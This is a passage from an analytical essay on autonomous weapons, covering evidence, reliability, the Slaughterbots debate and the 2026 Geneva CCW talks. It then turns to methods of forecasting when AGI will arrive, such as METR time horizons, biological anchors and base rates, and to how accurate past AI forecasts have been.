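The lack of a documented autonomous attack is weak evidence that none has happened. Anews observes that public information often doesn't reveal how far humans were involved in an attack, and this is unlikely to change. The damage doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target. Wreckage may contain a camera and a processor, which indicate what the drone could do, but the explosion may have destroyed the software settings that would show whether it attacked on its own. The army that launched the drone keeps the control logs, and publishing them would help its enemies.

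Even a recording of the radio signals wouldn't settle the question. Suppose an investigator initially thinks that 10% of strikes by some type of drone are ones in which the machine chose the target. Those strikes never involve a radio link in the final seconds. Because of jamming, 60% of the strikes in which a human chose the target don't either. If the investigator learns that a particular drone had no link when it hit, the probability that the machine chose becomes

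$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.16.$$

The evidence has moved the estimate from 10% to 16%. As jamming spreads, silence on the radio becomes even less informative.

The people who do know what happened also have reasons to mislead. Just Security points out that arms companies describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so the same feature might be called "fully autonomous" in a sales brochure and "operator-assisted" after a scandal. Governments can exaggerate how autonomous an enemy's weapons are to make the enemy look reckless, and play down the autonomy of their own.

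Human approval can mean very little. AI has automated or advised on parts of the targeting process in the war in Iran, before and after anyone fires a weapon. An officer may spend an hour or five seconds looking at a target that software has found and ranked before approving it, and the records would show a human decision either way. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also reports that unpublished US targeting doctrine, revised in April, warns that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The official's claim may well be true today, but outsiders can't check it, and Phalanx makes it hard to accept without qualification.

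### Existing isn't the same as working

A weapon can be autonomous and still perform poorly. The Harpy has a fairly easy task because an active radar emits a distinctive signal and few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar. It is much harder to tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It would also limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other objects may be military targets only temporarily. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then goes back to carrying passengers. Even if a weapon identified that bus correctly, attacking it after the troops had left could be a war crime.

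Reliability was central to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems weren't reliable enough to run them.

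Anthropic knows its own models better than outsiders do, and it was giving up business by refusing, so this is fairly good evidence about Claude. It is not much evidence about the Harpy or a drone that tracks vehicles, because these use much narrower software that engineers can test on the one task it performs. Someone could fully accept Amodei's argument and still believe autonomous weapons have existed since 1980.

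Little public data exists on how often military AI fails. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates US federal spending for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

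These results are less alarming than they might sound, since some of the projects are at an early stage, several aren't weapons, and a team that has identified risks may be more careful than one that hasn't. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because without it the Pentagon may not learn how often its systems make mistakes, and the public certainly won't.

Error rates matter more as weapons are used more often. If a drone attacks the wrong target in 1% of flights, 100 flights produce one such mistake on average and 100,000 flights produce 1,000. A commander could find a failure rate acceptable for a rare mission but intolerable for a weapon in daily use.

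### From common use to mass killing

The United States is preparing to use uncrewed weapons on a much larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise any new combatant command. The memo she obtained tasks the command with building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". But "unmanned" includes drones that pilots fly remotely, so the command could meet its deadline without deploying many weapons that choose their own targets.

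Mass use of autonomous weapons against military targets would be a major change in warfare but not necessarily a catastrophe. The strongest argument that they could become weapons of mass destruction comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In November 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to find and kill politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, replied in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered him there in January 2018.

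Scharre and Russell's group agreed on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre accepted that the basic technology was realistic, but objected that the film's scenario needed four further assumptions, which he considered questionable at best. Russell's group replied that autonomy makes killing scalable. An attack with 10,000 piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If the drones choose their own targets, a handful of people could launch all of them, and the size of the attack depends mainly on how many drones they can afford.

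Later events bear on each of Scharre's four assumptions:

- **Governments will mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.** Russia and Ukraine now build small armed drones by the million, which makes the production part of this assumption look much stronger than it did in 2017. Both countries build them mainly to fight each other's armies. But in May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had deliberately killed civilians with drones in Kherson, so it is unsafe to assume that governments would never use them this way. Human pilots flew those drones.
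- **There is no effective defence.** Scharre expected countermeasures to improve, and they have. Jamming, nets and interceptor drones stop many attacks in Ukraine. Jamming works much less well against a drone that doesn't need a radio link, however, and most schools and stadiums have no defences at all.
- **Governments can't keep such weapons away from terrorists.** A small drone with a camera and a processor is much easier to obtain than a missile, because most of the parts are civilian products. Explosives and reliable targeting software are harder to get. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.
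- **Terrorists can organise a large, coordinated attack.** Operation Spiderweb proved that an organisation can smuggle quadcopters across a hostile country and attack several sites together. But Ukraine's security service did this, after long preparation, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have come close.

Scharre's argument is strongest against the scenario in the film, since that scenario needs all four assumptions. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But they aren't independent. For example, mass production makes theft easier, and cheap drones make a large attack easier to organise. An attack by a government on a civilian population wouldn't depend on the last two assumptions. That possibility seems more serious, and the war in Ukraine has made it easier to imagine.

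No attack has killed people on the scale that Russell's group feared. This slightly favours Scharre's view, but eight years is too short a period to rule out a small annual risk. The remaining obstacles to such an attack are mostly defence, organisation and intent, so better drones alone won't settle the dispute. People who disagree about these obstacles can still discuss whether to restrict the weapons before anyone has proved the danger.

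### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to begin negotiating such restrictions at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. They agreed that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and will recommend its legal form in 2028. The instrument could be a binding protocol, but nobody has committed to one.

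Some delegations refused to let the experts "negotiate" an instrument, so the mandate has them "develop" one instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries at the conference wanted binding rules, and the United States and Russia opposed them. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want.

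Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while Anews reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. The mandate is progress, because governments had discussed the subject for more than ten years without agreeing to draft anything. But the UN Secretary-General had asked for much more, a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

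The positions states took in September suggest that two more years may not be enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law was sufficient and that states should decide for themselves how to control their weapons. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had made late changes to the experts' text and deleted important paragraphs, but still called the result a solid basis for negotiations.

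A binding treaty would also be hard to verify. On the chair's reading, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, and for many drones the only way to find out is to inspect the software. Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus in September on the understanding that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data. Other military powers are unlikely to agree to share more. So even if governments eventually ban some autonomous weapons, outsiders may struggle to tell whether anyone is using them.

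## How are arrival dates for AGI calculated, and where can the calculations fail?

People who agree on what AGI is still need a method for estimating when it will arrive. Some forecasters extend a trend in what AI can do, some model the research behind the trend, and others look at how long comparable projects have taken. One of these methods can give a date in 2027, while another gives AGI less than an even chance of arriving by 2100.

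### Extending a trend

Many recent forecasts start from METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has an AI system attempt them and fits a curve to the results:

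$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the system's success rate, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A 16-hour horizon means the system completes about half of the tasks that take a person two working days. The system may finish them much sooner.

If the horizon doubles every $D$ days, the time it needs to reach a target is

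$$T = D \times \log_2(\text{target} / \text{current}).$$

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose the target is 2,000 hours, about one working year. That is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Seven doublings would reach the target in late 2027 at 89 days each, mid-2028 at four months, and late 2029 at 196 days.

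METR's uncertainty interval for the Mythos preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. Repeating the calculation with these numbers gives the following dates for a 2,000-hour horizon.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | 89 days each | Four months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
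| 8.5 hours (low end) | 7.9 | February 2028 | October 2028 | June 2030 |
| 55 hours (high end) | 5.2 | June 2027 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 3 h 06 min (80% success) | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | March 2031 |

The doubling time affects the date more than the starting point does. Moving from one end of METR's interval to the other changes the date by eight months at the fastest rate and about 17 months at the slowest. Changing the doubling time from 89 to 196 days delays the date in the first row by two years.

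An 80% success rate is still low for most jobs. A curve through both of the Mythos preview's horizons reaches 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a few broken tasks would stop even a perfect system from scoring 99%. But an employer who needs reliable work shouldn't plan around the 50% dates.

Nobody knows which horizon to use as the target either. In *AI 2027*'s original forecast, the milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its engineers. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, notes that Eli Lifland thought this would require a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The difference is about six doublings, which would take two years if each doubling took four months.

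The seven-month doubling time now looks too long. A METR staff member calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that at that rate the best 50% horizon would be somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026, but the Mythos preview was already close to that in March.

But the fastest rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets. A company can easily multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but not once that part makes up most of the total. If the horizon doubles every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 196 days after that, it reaches 2,000 hours in December 2028.

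### What the horizons measure

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. If the estimates are twice the true times, the horizons calculated for the best systems are also roughly twice what they should be, and the forecast date for AGI moves later by the time one doubling takes.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the January 2026 version of its task suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Its estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The systems themselves had not changed, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall.

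The measurements are least reliable for the best systems. When a system completes most of the long tasks, a few failures determine its measured horizon, and the test suite can't show whether it would also complete tasks twice as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't regard them as robust. The trend looks faster or slower depending on which value is used, so the results for GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle how fast progress is.

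Even perfect measurements would leave a large gap between long software tasks and AGI. METR's tasks have clear goals, and software can usually check the results. A year's work for a scientist or manager also involves deciding what is worth doing, persuading colleagues, and learning from results that arrive months later. titotal adds that the people METR timed weren't top experts or familiar with the tasks. AI systems would have shorter horizons if they were compared with experts working on familiar code.

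Extrapolating to a 2,000-hour software horizon could give too early a date for AGI, because an AI that reached it might still fail LEAP's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The date could also be too late. A system with a much shorter horizon might do enough AI research to speed up later progress, and a straight line through past data doesn't account for that.

### Biological anchors

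In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a forecast using a method called "biological anchors." She estimated how much computation a human brain does, used biology to guess how much computation it might take to train a comparable AI, and projected how much computation developers would be able to afford. Her forecast was the year when they could afford the amount required.

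Tom Davidson's 2021 Open Philanthropy report on a different method, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, cites his colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate that matching the brain would take $10^{15}$ operations per second. Over the first 30 years of life, or about $10^9$ seconds, this adds up to $10^{24}$ operations. Cotra estimated that repeating all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution would take about $10^{41}$ operations.

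OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. That was within a factor of four of the lifetime anchor but more than 17 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor. Cotra spread her probability across these two anchors and several between them. According to Sarma and colleagues, her median arrival date was about 2050.

Companies have since passed the lifetime anchor by a wide margin without building anything that meets LEAP's definition of AGI, so that amount of computation isn't enough. The evolution anchor is so high that it barely narrows the range. A forecast between the two depends mostly on judgement, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological estimates can move it by decades. Analysts who have updated models of this kind with recent growth in computation and better algorithms get central dates around 2030. Few forecasters would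 now rely on the original 2050 date, but Cotra stated the method's assumptions explicitly enough for others to correct them.

### Modelling AI's effect on AI research

The AI Futures Project's current model also projects computation and algorithms, but it adds a feedback loop. Better AI systems write code and help researchers choose experiments, so researchers find better algorithms sooner and use them to build better AI systems. The model estimates when AI could take over coding by relating capability to METR's time horizons, and then estimates how long it would take to automate the rest of AI research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model.

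An equation that Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones helps to show when such a loop would keep accelerating:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the level of AI technology, $L$ is the amount of research effort, $\delta$ is a constant, and $\phi$ describes how past progress affects further progress. Evidence from other fields suggests that $\phi$ is below 1. With a constant number of human researchers, percentage growth in $A$ would then keep slowing, because $\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}$ is proportional to $A^{\phi - 1}$.

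Now suppose AI does the research, and research effort is proportional to $A^{\lambda}$. Percentage growth is then proportional to $A^{\phi + \lambda - 1}$. If $\phi + \lambda$ is above 1, the research effort added by each improvement in AI more than offsets the increasing difficulty, and percentage growth speeds up. If the sum is below 1, AI still helps, but percentage growth slows. For example, with $\phi = 0.2$, percentage growth speeds up if $\lambda = 1$ but slows if $\lambda = 0.5$.

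$\lambda$ will be low if research depends on things that better AI can't quickly supply, such as chips for experiments. Data could also run short. Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2026 that a shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

Small changes to models like these can greatly change their forecasts. Davidson built a more detailed model of the same feedback in 2023. The AI Futures Project thinks that some of that model's key parameters were badly wrong, and that correcting them moves its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

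### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed public criticism of the AI Futures Project's modelling concerns its first version, published in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*. In one branch of that model, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. titotal, a computational physicist, worked out what this implies. The first $n$ doublings take

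$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45 \times (1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months.}$$

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large $n$ becomes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

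titotal also showed how little the data constrain the choice of curve. Two curves fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress had become about two-thirds faster since 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistance made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster in 2022–2024.

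The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticisms in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The poor fit to past research speed came largely from a bug, and fixing it moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later. After all the corrections, including some from another critic, Lifland's median from this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

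But the project stood by faster-than-exponential growth and decided that its original 45% weight on this possibility was too low. Its main argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computation, the doublings must become easier at some point. The project also argues that very long tasks depend heavily on the same general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. For an AI with these skills, going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones.

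I find neither argument decisive.

The first argument doesn't show when doublings start to get easier, and the forecast depends on this happening within a few years. The project also conceded in its original write-up that METR grades systems on absolute success. People fail more often at longer tasks too, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon. Against the second argument, titotal points out that short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones, which could make long tasks harder for AI to learn.

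The date depends heavily on whether doubling times shrink or grow. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 and a four-month doubling time, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in December 2027 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and in May 2029 if each is 10% longer. METR's data can't yet rule out either, because its test suite is unreliable above 16 hours.

The reply argues that imperfect models are better than the alternative, "vibes". This is a good reason to build them, but a model can also make a guess look like a calculation. For example, *AI 2027*'s second forecasting method included a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research skills. titotal found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would master the test instead of the curve.

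### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence for the feedback loop is METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, from which the AI Futures Project calculated that AI made research 1.7 times as fast. AI would produce that speed-up if it did 40% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged ($1/0.6 \approx 1.7$). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work this way. A large speed-up today therefore doesn't show that a much larger one is close, because the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

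The main evidence against a large speedup is Naam's data, which show slow progress at OpenAI between June and October. If AI were greatly accelerating research across the industry, we would expect faster improvement there too. But four months at one company is a short test, and faster research may take time to produce better systems.

The shorter doubling times since 2024 are only weak evidence of feedback, because the growth of reinforcement learning could also explain them. If AI assistance is one reason horizons have been doubling every 89 days, a model that starts with 89 days and then adds the full benefit of AI assistance will count part of that benefit twice and give a date that is too early.

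AI probably accelerated AI research in 2026, at least at Anthropic. There is much less evidence about whether $\phi + \lambda$ is above 1, which a lasting acceleration depends on.

### Counting the years without AGI

Davidson's method uses almost no information about AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. By AGI, Davidson means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

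Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After $n$ failures, the rule gives the next attempt a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success, as if one success and one extra failure had already occurred. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is far too optimistic.

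Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, $f$. After $n$ years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n + 1/f)$. To find the chance of success within $k$ years, first multiply the chances of failing in each of them. Writing $N$ for $1/f$, this gives

$$\frac{n+N-1}{n+N} \times \frac{n+N}{n+N+1} \times \dots \times \frac{n+N+k-2}{n+N+k-1} = \frac{n+N-1}{n+N+k-1}.$$

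Almost everything cancels. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of success:

$$P = \frac{k}{n + 1/f + k - 1}$$

For the 16 years after 2020, with $n = 64$, the formula gives 8.9% if $f$ is 1/100 and 4.2% if it is 1/300, matching Davidson's published figures. For the ten years after 2026, with $n = 70$, the chances are 5.6% and 2.6%. They fell almost entirely because fewer years remain before 2036. With $f = 1/300$, six more years of failure lower the next year's chance only from 1/364 to 1/370.

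The choice of $f$ matters most. Davidson bases it on four reference classes, which are sets of past cases from which he takes base rates. One is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, where his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Another is technologies that transformed work and society, which are much rarer. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, but calls all the arguments for it "fairly weak". At 1/300, a person in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

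The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. As an alternative, Davidson counts every 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. On his assumptions, this computation grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, which makes about 4,100 failed attempts. He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. If spending on the largest run also rose from $4.6 million to $100 million, there would be about 770 more attempts by then, or about 1,470 if it rose to $100 billion.

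With Davidson's central settings, these cases put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7% and 13%, compared with 4% when he counts years. Part of the increase comes from adjusting the first-attempt chance. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for US research as a whole, so he treats a year of AI research as worth more than a typical year in another field. Including biological anchors and a later starting point raises his central computation-based estimate to 15%. Companies have already spent more than $100 million on single training runs, so his lower spending case is out of date.

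Davidson gives equal weight to counting years, researchers' work and computation, and estimates an overall chance of AGI of about 8% by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the combined results at about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

These numbers are low partly because the method ignores how close AI is to human performance. It counts years, so it gives the same answer whether AI can complete two-day software projects or can't write a sentence. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far less capable than AGI. That objection is much weaker now, and the omission may instead make the probabilities too low.

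A base rate is therefore most useful as a starting point. A 5.6% chance corresponds to odds of about 1 to 17. Raising it to 50% would require evidence that is 17 times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. Starting from 2.6%, the evidence would have to be 37 times as likely.

### Is it reasonable to average the methods?

The methods give different dates mostly because they use different evidence. Trend extrapolation relies on what AI systems have done since 2019, and the AI Futures model adds assumptions about how AI systems will affect research. Davidson's method deliberately leaves out the performance of AI systems. The methods also forecast different milestones, since a 2,000-hour software horizon isn't AGI by Davidson's definition.

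Averaging the dates makes little sense. Extrapolation gives a date around 2028 and Davidson's median is after 2100, so the average would be in the 2060s or later, a period that neither method singles out.

Averaging probabilities is easier to defend, as long as the weights reflect how likely each method is to be right. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2036 if the extrapolation is a good guide, and a 5.6% chance if it isn't. The average is 43% if the two possibilities get equal weight, but about 20% if the extrapolation gets a weight of only 20%. The answer depends largely on the weights, which none of the three methods supplies.

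The methods also share inputs. The AI Futures model uses METR's horizons, and Davidson's count of computation uses Cotra's projections of prices and spending. If two forecasts that share an input agree, both may contain the same error. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to examine the view of technological change behind each forecast instead of averaging forecasts as if they were independent.

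For most purposes it is better to start with a base rate and then decide how far newer evidence, such as METR's measurements of AI on software tasks, should move it. Someone who accepts all of those measurements could reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to well above 50% if they think long software tasks require most of the abilities AGI needs, or stay below 20% if they think the results mainly show that AI has become good at programming.

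## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

A good track record would be a reason to trust one forecaster or method over another, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, because there is no widely accepted example of AGI yet. The only evidence of accuracy comes from old predictions, some of which have already failed, and newer forecasts of smaller developments such as test scores and company revenues. Some of the newer forecasts were much too high, and others were much too low.

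### Is AGI always 20 years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It reduced each to a single date and classed 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. The two groups looked almost identical, with 34% of expert dates and 39% of non-expert dates falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One cynical explanation is that researchers who name a date 20 years away get credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before the prediction can be checked.

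The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model. As a result, five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but Sarma and colleagues still cited the original finding in 2026.

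AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates and other doubtful entries, and it sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date predicted since 2000 is 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 people, and they don't show which group is right.

The 20-year pattern remained after the corrections but looks weaker. Armstrong repeated his analysis with the better categories and found that 36% of predicted dates were 10 to 25 years ahead, a 15-year window. In the original data, the same share fell in a window only ten years wide. In the repeated analysis, 54% of the dates from AGI researchers were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

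The claim that AGI is *always* 20 years away is harder to defend. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that people made similar predictions before and after 2000, but all six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, the median across all the predictions. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to beat people at every task in 45 years, while those surveyed in December 2024 expected it in about 17.

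Even if forecasts always put AGI the same number of years away, that wouldn't prove that forecasters ignore the evidence. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, however many years have passed without it, will always have a median forecast about 20 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the whole set, and concluded that recent predictions probably contain the same errors. AI Impacts objects that predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AGI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed, and 10-year predictions make up half of those six but only a third of the original nine. If people's forecasting habits never change, failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set. The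 similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found is some evidence that habits had changed.

Their more theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they perform the same task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict AGI can do neither, while people who forecast next year's test scores come much closer to meeting both conditions.

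### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

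| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (the 57-subject exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so counting them as one big surprise is fairer than counting them as four.

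On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In both AI and climate technology, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so the AI results don't show that experts are generally better at forecasting their own subjects.

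Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming nothing would change or by extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts no catastrophe will be right until one happens, so success on these questions is weak evidence of skill at judging rare disasters.

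### Benchmark forecasts since then

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a separate series of forecasts in 2021. Forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022 would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year, which were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the next MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, again put almost no probability on the MMLU score that occurred.

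Many of these errors came from ranges that were too narrow. In their first answers in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. The best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023. The superforecasters had missed Minerva, a Google model that had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt says some of them may have run out of time. He thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range needs to be.

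Median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were much closer to the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results with predictions that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey at the end of 2024.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
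| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

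The forecasters were very optimistic about AI, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The table doesn't support a general rule that enthusiasts exaggerate both AI's abilities and its revenue.

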